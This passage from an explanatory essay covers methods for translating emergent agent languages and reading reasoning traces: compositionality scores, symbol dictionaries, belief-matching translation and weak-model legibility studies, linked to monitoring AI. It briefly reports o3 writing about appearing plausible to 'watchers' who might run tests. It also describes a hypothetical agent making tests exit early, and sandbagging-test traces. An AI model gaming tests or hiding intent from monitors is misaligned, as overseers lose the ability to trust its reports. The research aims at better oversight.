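A receiver could win every game with any of these languages, since no two objects share a message. In the tidy language, 1 means red, 2 means blue, 3 means circle and 4 means square, with the colour always first. The free-order language has the same vocabulary but puts the shape first for squares. In the tangled language, the first symbol gives the shape and the second gives the colour, but the meaning of the second symbol depends on the shape. For example, 3 means red for a circle and blue for a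 square.

The distance between two objects is the number of features in which they differ. The distance between two messages is the number of symbols we have to change, add or delete to turn one into the other. The four objects make six pairs. Two pairs (red circle with blue square, and red square with blue circle) differ in both features, and the other four differ in one. In the tidy language, the distances between messages equal the distances between objects, so the correlation is 1.

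In the tangled language, the messages that differ most belong to the two red objects and to the two blue ones, which differ only in shape. So two pairs are far apart as objects, two are far apart as messages, and none is far apart as both. If the distances were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of 2 × 2 ÷ 6, or 2/3 of a pair. With distances this simple, the correlation comes down to

(actual overlap − chance overlap) ÷ (greatest possible overlap − chance overlap) = (0 − 2/3) ÷ (2 − 2/3) = −0.5

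A score of −0.5 looks hopeless, although the first symbol gives the shape every time.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, proposed two scores for more specific kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message is about one feature only:

average over positions of [I(symbol; best feature) − I(symbol; next-best feature) ] ÷ H(symbol)

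I is the mutual information, the number of bits we learn about the feature from the symbol. H is the symbol's entropy, the most bits it could carry. In the tangled language, the first position has an entropy of 1 bit and carries 1 bit about shape and none about colour, so it scores 1. The second position carries no information about either feature alone, so it scores 0, and the average is 0.5.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement applies the same formula to the number of times each symbol occurs, ignoring position. The free-order language scores perfectly on this measure and 0.33 on the positional one.

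The scores therefore disagree about which of the two imperfect languages is more orderly. Chaabouni and colleagues made the same point with larger miniature languages, two of which had a topographic similarity of 0.75 but bag-of-symbols scores of 0.13 and 1. Someone who wants to use a single score has to guess what kind of structure the code has before measuring it. (*Machine translation with and without paired text* covers whether such scores predict how well a code translates.)

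### Whether orderly codes work better

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether agents need a compositional code to communicate about combinations of features they have never encountered. In their game, the receiver had to reconstruct the sender's input, which had two to four features with up to 100 values each. The researchers held back a tenth of the combinations for testing.

Given enough variety in training, the agents handled new combinations almost perfectly, but their success was only weakly related to the structure of their codes. The experimenters tried 141 settings, and success correlated significantly with any of the three scores in only four. In one setting, the codes that succeeded with more than 98 percent of new combinations had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72. Codes with high positional scores did usually succeed, with 90 percent of those above 0.5 handling new combinations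 well.

One of the more orderly codes, which described two features with three symbols, shows a difficulty a translator would face. The experimenters kept one symbol of each message and swapped the others for symbols from other messages. The receiver got the first feature right 89 percent of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second feature right 68 percent of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy on the corresponding feature to 100 percent. It resolved the ambiguity the other symbol left, so its meaning depended on the symbols around it. A dictionary could have reasonable entries for the second and third symbols, but I can't think of a useful entry for the first that wouldn't list its neighbours.

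 In another code that worked just as well, no single position gave the receiver more than 8 percent accuracy on either feature.

When the experimenters froze a sender and trained new receivers to understand it, the receivers learned faster if the code was more orderly. The correlation between orderliness and learning speed reached 0.87 in the main setting. A monitor is like a new receiver, so an orderly code would help it too. But the original players weren't rewarded for using a code that outsiders could learn, and neither are models trained with outcome reward.

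### From scores to dictionaries

None of these scores says what any symbol means. Adjusted mutual information, another common score, comes slightly closer, because it compares messages with human descriptions such as "red triangle":

(I − expected I) ÷ (larger of the two entropies − expected I)

Here I is the mutual information between messages and descriptions, and the expected value is the mutual information that random pairing would give. But the score treats each message as a single unit, so if each of our four objects came up many times, all three made-up languages would score 1.

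Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, produce a dictionary that pairs the agents' symbols with human concepts. They count how often each symbol occurs in messages about each concept, then use a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total count. Dividing that total by the number of symbols or concepts in each example, whichever is larger, summed over all examples, gives a score between 0 and 1.

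The tidy and free-order languages both score 1. The tangled language scores 0.75, even though half of its dictionary is wrong. The algorithm correctly pairs symbol 1 with "circle" and symbol 2 with "square", but symbols 3 and 4 each occur equally often with red and blue, so it arbitrarily pairs one with "red" and the other with "blue". The dictionary doesn't show which entries are wrong.

The results on real emergent codes were modest. In a game about coloured shapes with 17 concepts, one sender used 11 symbols, and the algorithm could match only 10 concepts, although the receiver classified 84 percent of the objects correctly. In a harder game with 50 concepts and descriptions of up to four features, the matching scores fell to 0.23 and 0.24, while the receivers were still right 77 and 63 percent of the time. Levy and colleagues point out that the method also maps single symbols rather than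 translating whole messages.

A single symbol may also be the wrong unit to match. In English, "stop sign" has a meaning that we can't get by looking up "stop" and "sign" separately. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, look for the smallest meaningful pieces of a message, which linguists call morphemes. Their algorithm calculates the mutual information between every run of symbols and every combination of features, picks the strongest pair, deletes that pair wherever it occurs, and repeats the process with what is left. Deleting the pair stops the algorithm from explaining the same piece of a message twice.

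To test their algorithm, they generated artificial languages with known morphemes and added complications such as synonyms and meaningless symbols. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its proposed morphemes that are correct with the share of the true morphemes it finds. Their algorithm averaged 0.79, against about 0.38 for statistical translation models from the 1990s.

They also ran the algorithm on English captions, using the objects labelled in each photograph as the meanings. It correctly paired "cat" with cat, both "bike" and "bicycle" with bicycle, and "skier" with a person plus skis. But it also paired "kitchen" with oven, "street" with car and "snow" with skis. The labels didn't include kitchens, streets or snow, so the algorithm paired those words with objects that usually appeared alongside them. We can spot these mistakes only because we know English.

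It is much harder to tell what went wrong on emergent languages. In one game the sender had to describe single shapes, and the basic meanings were five shapes and six colours. The algorithm found 1,124 morphemes. Its list of the strongest pairs matches symbol 29 with ellipse, rectangle, triangle, grey, green and white. Perhaps the agents had a huge number of synonyms, since Boldt and Mortensen note that the reward discourages ambiguity but not synonyms. Or perhaps the algorithm cut the messages in the wrong places. An emergent language has no known correct set of morphemes to check against, so the algorithm's good score on artificial languages can't show which explanation is right.

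The results are easier to believe in a more abstract game, where "3 6" was translated as "not grey", "7 7" as "not blue" and "6 12 6 12" as "green or yellow".

### Players that could describe noise

All of these methods can find a strong association between a symbol and a feature that the sender isn't using. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) showed how badly such an association can mislead in *How agents see things*. They rebuilt the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, in which agents receive each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition network. They trained some agents with both players seeing the same photographs, and others with the players seeing different photographs of the same two kinds of object. Then they tested both groups on random numbers instead of photographs.

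| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. The noise contained no dogs or chairs, so the agents must have been able to win by comparing low-level properties of the two inputs.

The agents' internal representations support the same conclusion. In the same-photograph game, the two players ended up representing the similarities between pictures in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.98), but these similarities had drifted from those in the original image data (a correlation of 0.33). Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the image data but −0.27 in the sender's representations. The sender's similarity between a photograph of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone was 0.94.

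A symbol can match a category better than chance without naming it. Photographs of animals probably share colours and textures that photographs of weapons lack, so a sender that compares textures will often use the same symbols for animals. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that swapping which of two noise inputs was the target changed the sender's symbol more than 99 percent of the time. They took this as a sign that symbols described the contrast between the two inputs, not either input alone. This is weak evidence by itself, because a sender that named objects would also change its symbol when the target changed from a dog to a chair.

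They concluded that the agents had extracted no information about kinds of object, which seems too strong for the version with different photographs. Players who won 83 percent of those games must have used something that different photographs of a beaver have in common. But a researcher who looked only at the photographs and symbols could easily have written a plausible dictionary that was wrong about what the sender was doing.

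### Substitutes for the list in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces come with no list of features to match against, so some recent work classifies each piece of reasoning by what it does instead of what it is about.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) uses a classifier to label parts of traces as moves such as checking, hypothesizing and backtracking. Before training, the model made 2.8 recognisable moves per trace on hard olympiad mathematics. After it had learned to imitate solutions to puzzles, it made 19.6, and checks rose from 0.1 to 4.0 per trace, although the training had included no mathematics. Such counts could help detect changes in how a model reasons. But if a model began to mark its checks with an odd word, the classifier might miss them, making it look as though the model had stopped checking.

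*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gives each category of sentence a written definition. For example, it defines "reevaluation signals" as brief interruptions that question a claim the model has just made, typically beginning with "Wait, but". The definition excludes general uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". This exclusion is useful because it allows the definition to be tested on new sentences and found wrong.

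Counting words can at least find the ones that need a translation, though it doesn't show what they mean. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) compares word frequencies in traces with those in reference answers, and finds that "premise" and "explanation" are much more common in the traces. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares phrases across differently trained models, and finds that DeepSeek's training method made connecting phrases such as "This gives" rarer than they were in a weaker model, while an alternative method kept them near the weaker model's rate. A monitor might well miss the disappearance of a connecting phrase, since it leaves no strange word to notice.

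For coding agents, the record of commands could replace the old tables. A researcher could pair each passage with what the agent did next and run Boldt and Mortensen's algorithm on the pairs. This might work for words about actions, but it would probably repeat the "kitchen" mistake with words about plans or suspicions, translating each one as whichever command tends to follow it.

### Testing a proposed meaning

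Without a list of known features, we can still study how a word is used. We can collect every context in which it occurs, propose a meaning, and test whether that meaning predicts new cases. The test is essential because a reader can make almost any meaning fit examples they have already seen.

For example, o3 wrote in one trace that it wanted "to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests". In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) takes "watchers" to mean people who might be looking at the trace. A commenter on that essay thought it was religious language, like a person's talk of supernatural beings who monitor thoughts. If 1a3orn is right, the word should appear near talk of logs, graders and tests, whereas a religious term should appear near talk of morality and judgement, including in tasks where nobody seems to be testing the model.

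For a fair test, the experimenter would divide the traces by task and use only half of them to write the definition. In the other half, the experimenter would blank out the word wherever it occurs, along with other words in similar places. One reader would use the definition to guess which blanks had contained the word, and another would guess without it. The definition is useful only if the first reader does clearly better, since both will be able to guess many of the answers from the surrounding text. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* takes a similar precaution. Its judge model is given only one reasoning step when deciding whether that step relies on earlier context, because the rest of the trace could fill in the missing information.

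The noise result suggests also checking whether the word appears in contexts where its supposed meaning would not apply. Apollo made a comparison of this kind and found that o3's odd words were more common in science questions than in tests for deception. The experimenter would also have to analyze different stages of training separately, because "watchers" changed its meaning during training.

No one seems to have published a test like this for o3's odd words. Quicker experiments have given confusing results. One user added some of the words to a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 ignored them. When the user substituted other random words, o3 commented on them, which suggested that it treats its own odd words as empty padding. But when someone else repeated the request with the substitute words, o3 barely mentioned them.

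Even a definition that passed the test could be empty. In o3's traces from a test of deliberate underperformance, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" are in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Anyone who has seen the phrase can predict the word almost perfectly without knowing whether it means anything. Boldt and Mortensen's approach would treat the whole phrase as one unit, which is probably right, but that leaves only the other 14 occurrences as evidence about "marinade" as a separate word.

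## Translating by the beliefs a message produces

A table of symbols and features shows what tends to be present when an agent sends a message, but a listener may not learn those things from the message. Andreas and colleagues, who trained the robot cars that exchange lists of numbers at a junction, instead count two messages as having the same meaning if both lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. To translate a robot's message, we work out what someone who knew the robots' language would conclude from it, then look for an English phrase that would lead an English speaker to the same conclusion.

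The method doesn't need paired text, meaning examples of the same content in both languages. No such text exists, because nobody speaks both English and neuralese. We couldn't create it by putting a robot and a person in the same spot on the road and pairing their messages, since the robot might be reporting its position while the person announces a left turn.

### From a message to a belief

A listener usually knows something already, such as where their own car is. Call that view *b*, the speaker's state *a* and the message *m*. Bayes' rule then gives the listener's belief after the message:

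belief in *a* = P(*m* | *a*) × P(*b* | *a*) ÷ sum over all states *a′* of P(*m* | *a′*) × P(*b* | *a′*)

A state becomes more credible if a speaker in that state would be likely to send this message, and if the state fits what the listener can see. The formula leaves out how likely each state was beforehand, which makes no difference if all of them were equally likely. The calculation describes what an ideal listener would conclude, though people and robots don't generally do it.

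Two messages can produce the same belief in one listener and different beliefs in another. To a driver in the second row of the map, "I'm above you" and "I'm in the top row" say the same thing. To a driver in the bottom row, the first says very little. The score for translating a robot message *r* as a human phrase *h* is therefore an average over situations:

q(*r*, *h*) = average over *a* and *b* of KL(belief from *r* and *b* ‖ belief from *h* and *b*)

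The average gives most weight to situations in which a robot would probably send *r* and a person would probably say *h*. Sullivan and Koller define drift with the same divergence, KL, but here the belief from *r* replaces human writing and the belief from *h* replaces the model's writing. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest score. The divergence is infinite if the phrase rules out a state that the robot's message leaves open, but it may increase very little if the phrase leaves open a state the robot has ruled out. This asymmetry is useful because it tends to make the method select a vague translation over an overconfident one.

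When a state is a photograph of a bird, summing over every possible state is impossible, so Andreas and colleagues estimate the score from samples. Their program draws a speaker's state and a listener's view at random, then draws some alternative states that would fit the same view. It calculates both beliefs over this small set and the divergence between them, repeats this for many draws, and takes the weighted average. It scores every phrase on a list this way and picks the one with the lowest score.

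### A common word and a rare one

In a made-up case, the target is crimson, orange or violet, each equally likely, and the listener has no other information. The candidate translations are "warm" and "red". Each word's figure is the chance that a person's description of the colour includes it, and one description can include both.

| | Crimson | Orange | Violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the robot sends its message | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
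| Chance that a person says "warm" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a person says "red" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Belief after the robot's message | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Belief after "warm" | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Belief after "red" | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

An ordinary translation system would look for the word that people most often use when the robot sends this message. By that standard "warm" wins easily:

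"warm": 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.90

"red": 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25

But a listener who hears "warm" can't choose between crimson and orange, while the robot's message clearly indicates crimson. A filler word that appeared in every description would score even higher on this measure, at 1, but give the listener no information.

Belief matching reverses the choice:

"warm": 0.8 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.47) + 0.2 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.47) = 0.25

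"red": 0.8 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.83) + 0.2 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.14) = 0.04

People don't say "red" very often, but when they do, it tells the listener nearly the same thing as the robot's message.

The same reasoning applies when people have several ways of playing a game. Most drivers might give their position relative to the other car, while a few give map coordinates. If the robots also use coordinates, belief matching finds those few players' phrases, however rare they are. Andreas and colleagues prove this for the case where one group's phrases match the robots' messages exactly and no other group uses the same phrases.

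If no human phrase comes close, the method still returns the best available one, but the score shows that the match is poor. A dictionary that only pairs symbols with concepts doesn't show this. The score can't prevent the "kitchen" mistake, because it only detects differences between states that someone has thought to include.

### How much a translation can cost

The score takes no account of what the listener does with a message, so we might worry that a translation could preserve the belief and still ruin the game. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for a simplified game, in which the speaker sends one message and the listener takes one action. The reward runs from 0 to 1, and the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward given their belief. If the translation has a score of at most *D*, then

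expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward with a shared language − √(2*D*)

The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that if the divergence between two beliefs is *D*, the probabilities they give to any set of states differ by at most √(*D*/2). The expected reward of any one action therefore also differs by at most √(*D*/2). The listener may overrate the action they take and underrate the one they should have taken, and two errors of √(*D*/2) add up to √(2*D*).

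In the colour example, suppose that the listener has to name the target. After the robot's own message, they say "crimson" and are right 80 percent of the time. After "red", they also say "crimson", so the translation loses no accuracy. After "warm", they have to guess between crimson and orange, and are right 50 percent of the time. The formula allows a loss of up to 28 points for "red" and 70 points for "warm", while the actual losses are 0 and 30, so the guarantee is loose. Once *D* reaches 0.5, it guarantees nothing, because the allowed loss is the whole reward.

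### The right action for the wrong reason

A listener with a good belief will act reasonably well, but it can also act well without one. Andreas and colleagues show this with a game about three shapes. One is large and has few sides. The other two have many sides, and they are a large hexagon and a small shape. The speaker knows which shape is the target, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small".

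The speaker's language has a name for each shape, but the listener's has only the words "few" and "many". Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief, but the listener then can't tell which lever to pull, because one of the many-sided shapes is small. The translation "few" is false, but it guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever.

Some researchers define a message's meaning by the behaviour it produces, and on that definition "few" is the correct translation. It would also be the sensible choice if we only wanted people and robots to play well together. Andreas and colleagues defined meaning by the beliefs a message produces because they also wanted people to understand the robots.

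Much like the player with the levers, a monitor often has only two options, to raise an alarm or stay quiet. Suppose an odd phrase in an agent's trace means that the agent plans to make the tests exit early. The false translation "I will delete the user's files" would also make the monitor raise the alarm, so training a translator only on whether alarms were justified would not favor the true translation. Investigators would look for deleted files, find none, and probably dismiss a real warning as a false one. A translation has to produce the right belief if people will use it for anything beyond the decision the translator was trained on.

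### How well it worked

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the first, the speaker has to indicate one of two colours, and in the second, one of two photographs of birds. The third is the driving game. The researchers paid pairs of people to play it online and told them that they were driving in thick fog near another car. Players could send only one to three words at a time. The pairs played 382 games on five small maps, and the researchers kept 100 of these for testing.

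The main test checks the listener's belief. The listener gets a translated message and two possible states, and guesses which one the speaker was in. Here are the percentages of correct guesses:

| Speaker, translation and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot to simulated person, random phrase | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Robot to simulated person, most frequent phrase | 72 | 57 | 45 |
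| Robot to simulated person, belief matching | 86 | 75 | 57 |
| Person to simulated person, no translation | 83 | 77 | 77 |
| Robot to robot, no translation | 100 | 95 | 85 |

The method worked about as well as could be hoped in the first two games. With colours, the simulated person understood the robot's translated messages slightly better than messages from people, probably because the robots had a better way of describing colours and the translation preserved it.

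The driving result is much weaker. The translations raised accuracy from 50 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the way to the 77 percent achieved with people's own messages. Choosing the most frequent phrase gave 45 percent, which is worse than guessing. Driving is also the game that most resembles a reasoning trace, because it takes many steps and players can follow many strategies.

The listener in this test was a simple program that the researchers had fitted to human data. It agreed with real people's judgments 83 percent of the time for colours and 77 percent for the other two games. Since chance agreement would be 50 percent, the program was only a rough substitute for a person. The translator had also learned how people talk from the same kind of data, so peculiarities in that data could have inflated its score with this listener. A seven-point advantage over chance might disappear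 with real listeners.

A second test measured the reward in the driving game. The researchers replayed a recorded human game while a robot drove the other car and received translations of the human's messages. The robot earned 1.54 on average with belief matching, 1.49 with the most frequent match and 1.35 with random translations. Two robots sharing a language earned 1.93. The completion rate was 67 percent with either of the first two methods and 64 percent with random translations, so most of a robot's success evidently didn't depend on understanding the other driver. The test also translated English into neuralese, which is the opposite of what a monitor needs.

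### What a reasoning trace supplies

Message probabilities are easier to get from a language model than from the robots. Andreas and colleagues had to train an extra network to estimate how a robot chose its messages. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token as it writes, so its developer can look up exactly how likely it was to write "illusions" at any point in a trace.

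But these probabilities depend on everything the model has written so far. The robots also had a memory of earlier turns, but the extra network did not use it, to keep the calculation simple. That may have contributed to the poor result in the driving game, where a message could refer to something several moves earlier. In a trace thousands of tokens long, ignoring the earlier text would discard most of what determines the next word.

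The states are harder to supply, especially for a line in a mathematical proof, but narrower questions are easier. For example, a developer who wants to know whether an odd phrase means a coding agent has noticed weak tests could prepare many projects, half with sound tests and half with tests that are easy to fool. If the agent writes the phrase four times as often in the second group, a listener who started with even odds should be 80 percent confident, after reading it, that the tests are weak. This gives the belief only for the question the developer already had in mind, so it wouldn't reveal that the phrase was really about something else.

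People would then have to do the same task, so the translator could learn what they say in each state. A company could pay programmers to think aloud while they work on the same projects. It would be much harder to find people who could think aloud through a proof no human has managed.

Finally, the translator chooses from a short list. For colours, the list contained single words that appeared at least five times in the data. For birds, it contained the 50 most common two-word phrases, and for driving, every message that people had sent more than three times. No such list would cover a passage of reasoning, which can mean indefinitely many things. Another language model could propose candidates to be ranked by the score, but computing the score would still require the states and the human data.

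A later paper, *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020), did without a list of phrases. It gave the listener a model that turns each message into a prediction of what the listener will see next, including objects currently out of view. Researchers can display the prediction as an image to see what the listener now believes. This works for small grid worlds, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent image for a line in a reasoning trace about abandoning one approach to a proof.

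The standard for a good translation carries over to reasoning traces much more easily than the procedure does. We can judge a reading of a trace by how well it lets someone predict things about the writer, even if nobody can calculate a belief over every possible state. Sullivan and Koller already applied a simple version of this standard when they tested whether small models could predict the writer's answer from part of a trace.

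### Giving traces to weaker readers

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models with public weights, using problems from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and the logic section of a law school entrance exam. The test was meant to measure what they called weak-to-strong legibility, which is how easily a weak model can use a strong model's reasoning. This matters because companies often want a cheap, trusted model to monitor an expensive one.

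The readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, two small models, neither trained to reason at length. Each received a problem and the opening part of a trace that had led to the right answer, then continued the trace and gave its own answer. The experimenters repeated this at every third sentence of the trace and averaged the reader's accuracy over all the cut-off points, from the first 2 percent of the trace to the whole of it. Phi solved only about a fifth of the mathematics problems unaided, but averaged 53 percent when given part or all of a trace.

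These readers saw the question, unlike Sullivan and Koller's, and they were scored on whether their answers were right rather than whether they matched the writer's. The score therefore measures how much a trace helps, which isn't quite the same as whether the reader has understood the writer.

These are the rankings for five of the 12 writers, where 1 is the most helpful. The last column leaves out partial traces that already contained the answer.

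| Writer | Writer's accuracy | Rank, all subjects | Rank, mathematics | Rank, mathematics, answer not yet stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 2 | 1 |

More accurate writers tended to be less helpful (correlation −0.39). But Kimi and R1 were among the most accurate writers and also among the most helpful, so Roytburg and colleagues go too far in concluding that the highest-performing models rank lowest, though GPT-OSS-120B does fit that description. They give a narrow margin of error for the correlation, from −0.42 to −0.36, but they calculated it by resampling traces from the same 12 models. Using 12 different models could easily change the correlation by more than that.

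Longer traces helped more (a correlation of 0.68), partly because they spell out more steps. The link between accuracy and unhelpfulness hardly changed when the experimenters controlled for length. Answers that appear early in a trace are a more serious problem, because a reader can copy them without understanding much. When the experimenters excluded partial traces that already stated the answer, Kimi fell from first to sixth place in mathematics and from second to ninth in science. The overall ranking, though, was still similar to the original (a correlation of 0.81).

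The choice of reader mattered surprisingly little. On a subset of the mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B, a model about 18 times the size of Phi, ranked the writers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. A test with small readers may therefore give some indication of how well a more capable reader would do. But no people took part, and the test left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because those companies release only summaries of their traces. Nobody has published a comparable test on o3's dialect.

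### Helpful traces and undetected errors

Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether helpful traces are easier to monitor. They gave small models a problem with a complete trace and asked them whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the faulty traces were real failures on hard problems. They made the others by having Google's Gemini insert a subtle mistake into a correct trace and carry it through to a wrong answer.

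In mathematics, monitoring worked better on traces from the more helpful writers. The correlation between a writer's helpfulness and Phi's F1 score as a monitor was 0.85 for inserted errors and 0.81 for real ones. Controlling for length reduced the correlations to 0.75 and 0.58. GPT-OSS-120B's traces were particularly hard to check, with Phi's F1 at 0.83 for inserted errors but only 0.47 for the model's own mistakes.

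In science, by contrast, Phi detected none of Kimi's real mistakes and 2.5 percent of R1's, although these were two of the three most helpful writers. It detected 35 percent of the mistakes of GPT-OSS-20B, which ranked seventh. Across all the writers, Phi tended to detect a smaller share of real errors when the traces were more helpful, though this relationship was no longer clear after controlling for length. Phi was barely better than chance at judging science anyway, because it lacked the knowledge to check the facts.

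Belief matching aims to give the reader the same belief the writer held, even when that belief is wrong. A translator that faithfully renders a mistaken argument has therefore done its job, and someone else has to find the mistake.

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same trace for a medical calculation, with any statement of the answer removed, and measured how often the models agreed. Agreement rose from a baseline of 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, and the models often agreed on a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 43 percent right with its own reasoning and 26 percent with reasoning from a weaker model, OpenThinker-7B.

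In the same experiment, Pal and colleagues trained two small models with outcome reward. Their traces then led other models to agree more often, up from 11 to 39 percent for one trained model and from 25 to 46 percent for the other. Sullivan and Koller found that outcome reward made some traces harder to follow, but they compared it with supervised training rather than with the model before training, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Pal and colleagues' result suggests that, at this scale, a model that gets better at a task may also become easier to follow.

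### Predicting the answer without knowing the intent

A reader can predict a model's answer by understanding the model or by getting better at the problem. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates the two effects. A judge model that read a Llama model's reasoning became 24.0 points better at predicting that model's answers. When the judge used the same reasoning to predict other models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the task, and the rest was specific to the Llama model. Anyone who tests a translation of a trace should make the same comparison, because a translator could score well by solving the problem itself and writing a plausible argument.

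Readers who can follow a trace may still not know which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models continue their reasoning 50 times from each step and recorded how often they reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made an error, in two sentences that look equally important on the page. The first did not change its chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave. The second time, it checked the coordinates of a single point, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

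Du and colleagues then trained reader models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. These readers reached about half of the best score the noise in the data allowed when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20 percent of it when the answer was right. A fluent translation wouldn't solve this problem, since the traces were already in ordinary language.

Intent is harder still, because different intentions can lead to the same answer. Suppose one coding agent fixes a bug so that the tests pass, and another makes the tests exit early so that they appear to pass. A reader who predicts "the tests will pass" is right about both. To tell them apart, the reader has to predict something that differs between an honest agent and a cheating one, such as which file the agent will edit next or what it will do if the tests can't be skipped.

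The state-guessing game of Andreas and colleagues suggests how to set this up. We could hide everything the agent did after a certain passage, give a reader the translated passage, and ask which of two continuations actually followed it. The other continuation would come from a different run on the same task. A second reader would make the same choice using a translation of some other passage from that task. If the first reader did no better than the second, the translation would have given the first reader information only about the task.

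Even a reader who passed this test would know only what the trace revealed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted models partway through their reasoning and made them answer at once. On fairly easy factual questions, the models often gave their eventual answer long before a monitor could find it in the trace, and decoders could also recover it early from the models' internal activations. Even a perfect translation of the early part of such a trace would have made the model seem undecided. On harder science questions, the gap was smaller, and for DeepSeek-R1 the monitor's accuracy rose at almost the same rate as the model's own.

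The driving game avoided this problem because the speaker's state included the square that the car was trying to reach. A listener's belief about the speaker was therefore partly a belief about its goal, and the researchers could check that belief because they had assigned the goal themselves. Nobody assigns a goal like cheating to a commercial model, so there is usually no record to check a reader's belief against. A developer could create one by training several copies of a model to pursue different hidden goals, then asking people who had read only the translated traces to match each copy to its goal.

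## Machine translation with and without paired text

Ordinary translation systems learn from paired text, such as the English and French records of the same parliamentary debate. Andreas and colleagues did without it. In a game about photographs, though, we can make rough pairs without a bilingual speaker by matching each message from the sender with a human-written caption for the same picture. More recent work did without these pairs too, using only a collection of messages and a separate collection of captions.

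### Captions in place of a bilingual speaker

In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) paired agents' messages with English captions. They trained senders in a referential game on 50,000 photographs, then had each sender describe 50,000 other photographs that already had captions. They used these pairs to train a translation model to turn the messages into the captions.

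One sender described a large airplane in flight as 2340, 2403, 2308, 320 and eleven more numbers. The researchers could find only loose patterns by eye. For example, messages about vehicles seemed to begin with 2340, and messages about rooms in a home with a run of 1777s.

The researchers mainly wanted an easy way to measure how close an emergent language is to human ones, not to read its messages. They reasoned that closer languages are easier to translate, as French is easier to translate into English than Chinese is. They gave the translator only two passes through the data, since a code that resembles English should be quick to learn. They scored its output with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that the translation and the caption share in the same order.

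To find out whether the measure was any good, they needed something for it to predict. A language model that first trains on emergent messages gets better at learning a human language from a small amount of text. Pre-training on just 2 million tokens of messages lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by an average of 24.6 percent across ten languages. Some emergent languages help more than others, and the translation score was the best guide to which:

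| Measure of the emergent language | Correlation with benefit for Romanian | Correlation with benefit for Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Translation score | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Success in the game | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The comparison covered 200 versions of the senders, ten saved from each of only 20 training runs. Versions from the start of training had low translation scores, low success and little benefit, which alone would produce a fairly high correlation. The gap between 0.76 and 0.67 is therefore weak evidence. The failure of topographic similarity is more striking because it was a popular score.

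In one setting, the translation score levelled off after about 300 training steps, when the receiver still chose the right picture only about half the time. An outside translator with captions could already translate the messages about as well as it ever would while the receiver was still learning to interpret them.

A caption and a message paired with the same photograph may be about different things in it. If a sender compares textures, the translator will learn that a certain texture symbol goes with the word "zebra", and will write "zebra" whenever the symbol appears. It has learned what people write about the pictures that get this message. This is the same "kitchen" mistake, but the output is now a fluent sentence.

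### Learning from two separate piles

Levy and colleagues also thought that pairs could bias a translation. They gave their system the messages from the giraffe game and English captions from the same collection of photographs, but did not tell it which caption went with which message. They adapted an existing method for translating human languages with little or no paired text.

It starts with a language model that has learned which words tend to go together by training on a large amount of English. The model then continues training on the agents' messages and the captions. At first, symbol 53 is an unknown word. By the end of this stage, the model represents symbols and English words in one shared set of internal vectors, which provides a starting point for estimating which symbols correspond to which words.

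The next stage combines two exercises. In one, called denoising, the program damages a caption by shuffling, deleting and blanking out some of its words, and the model learns to restore it. "A train is traveling down the tracks" might become "A is train ___ down tracks". The model also learns to restore damaged messages. This teaches it to produce a well-formed caption or message even from poor input.

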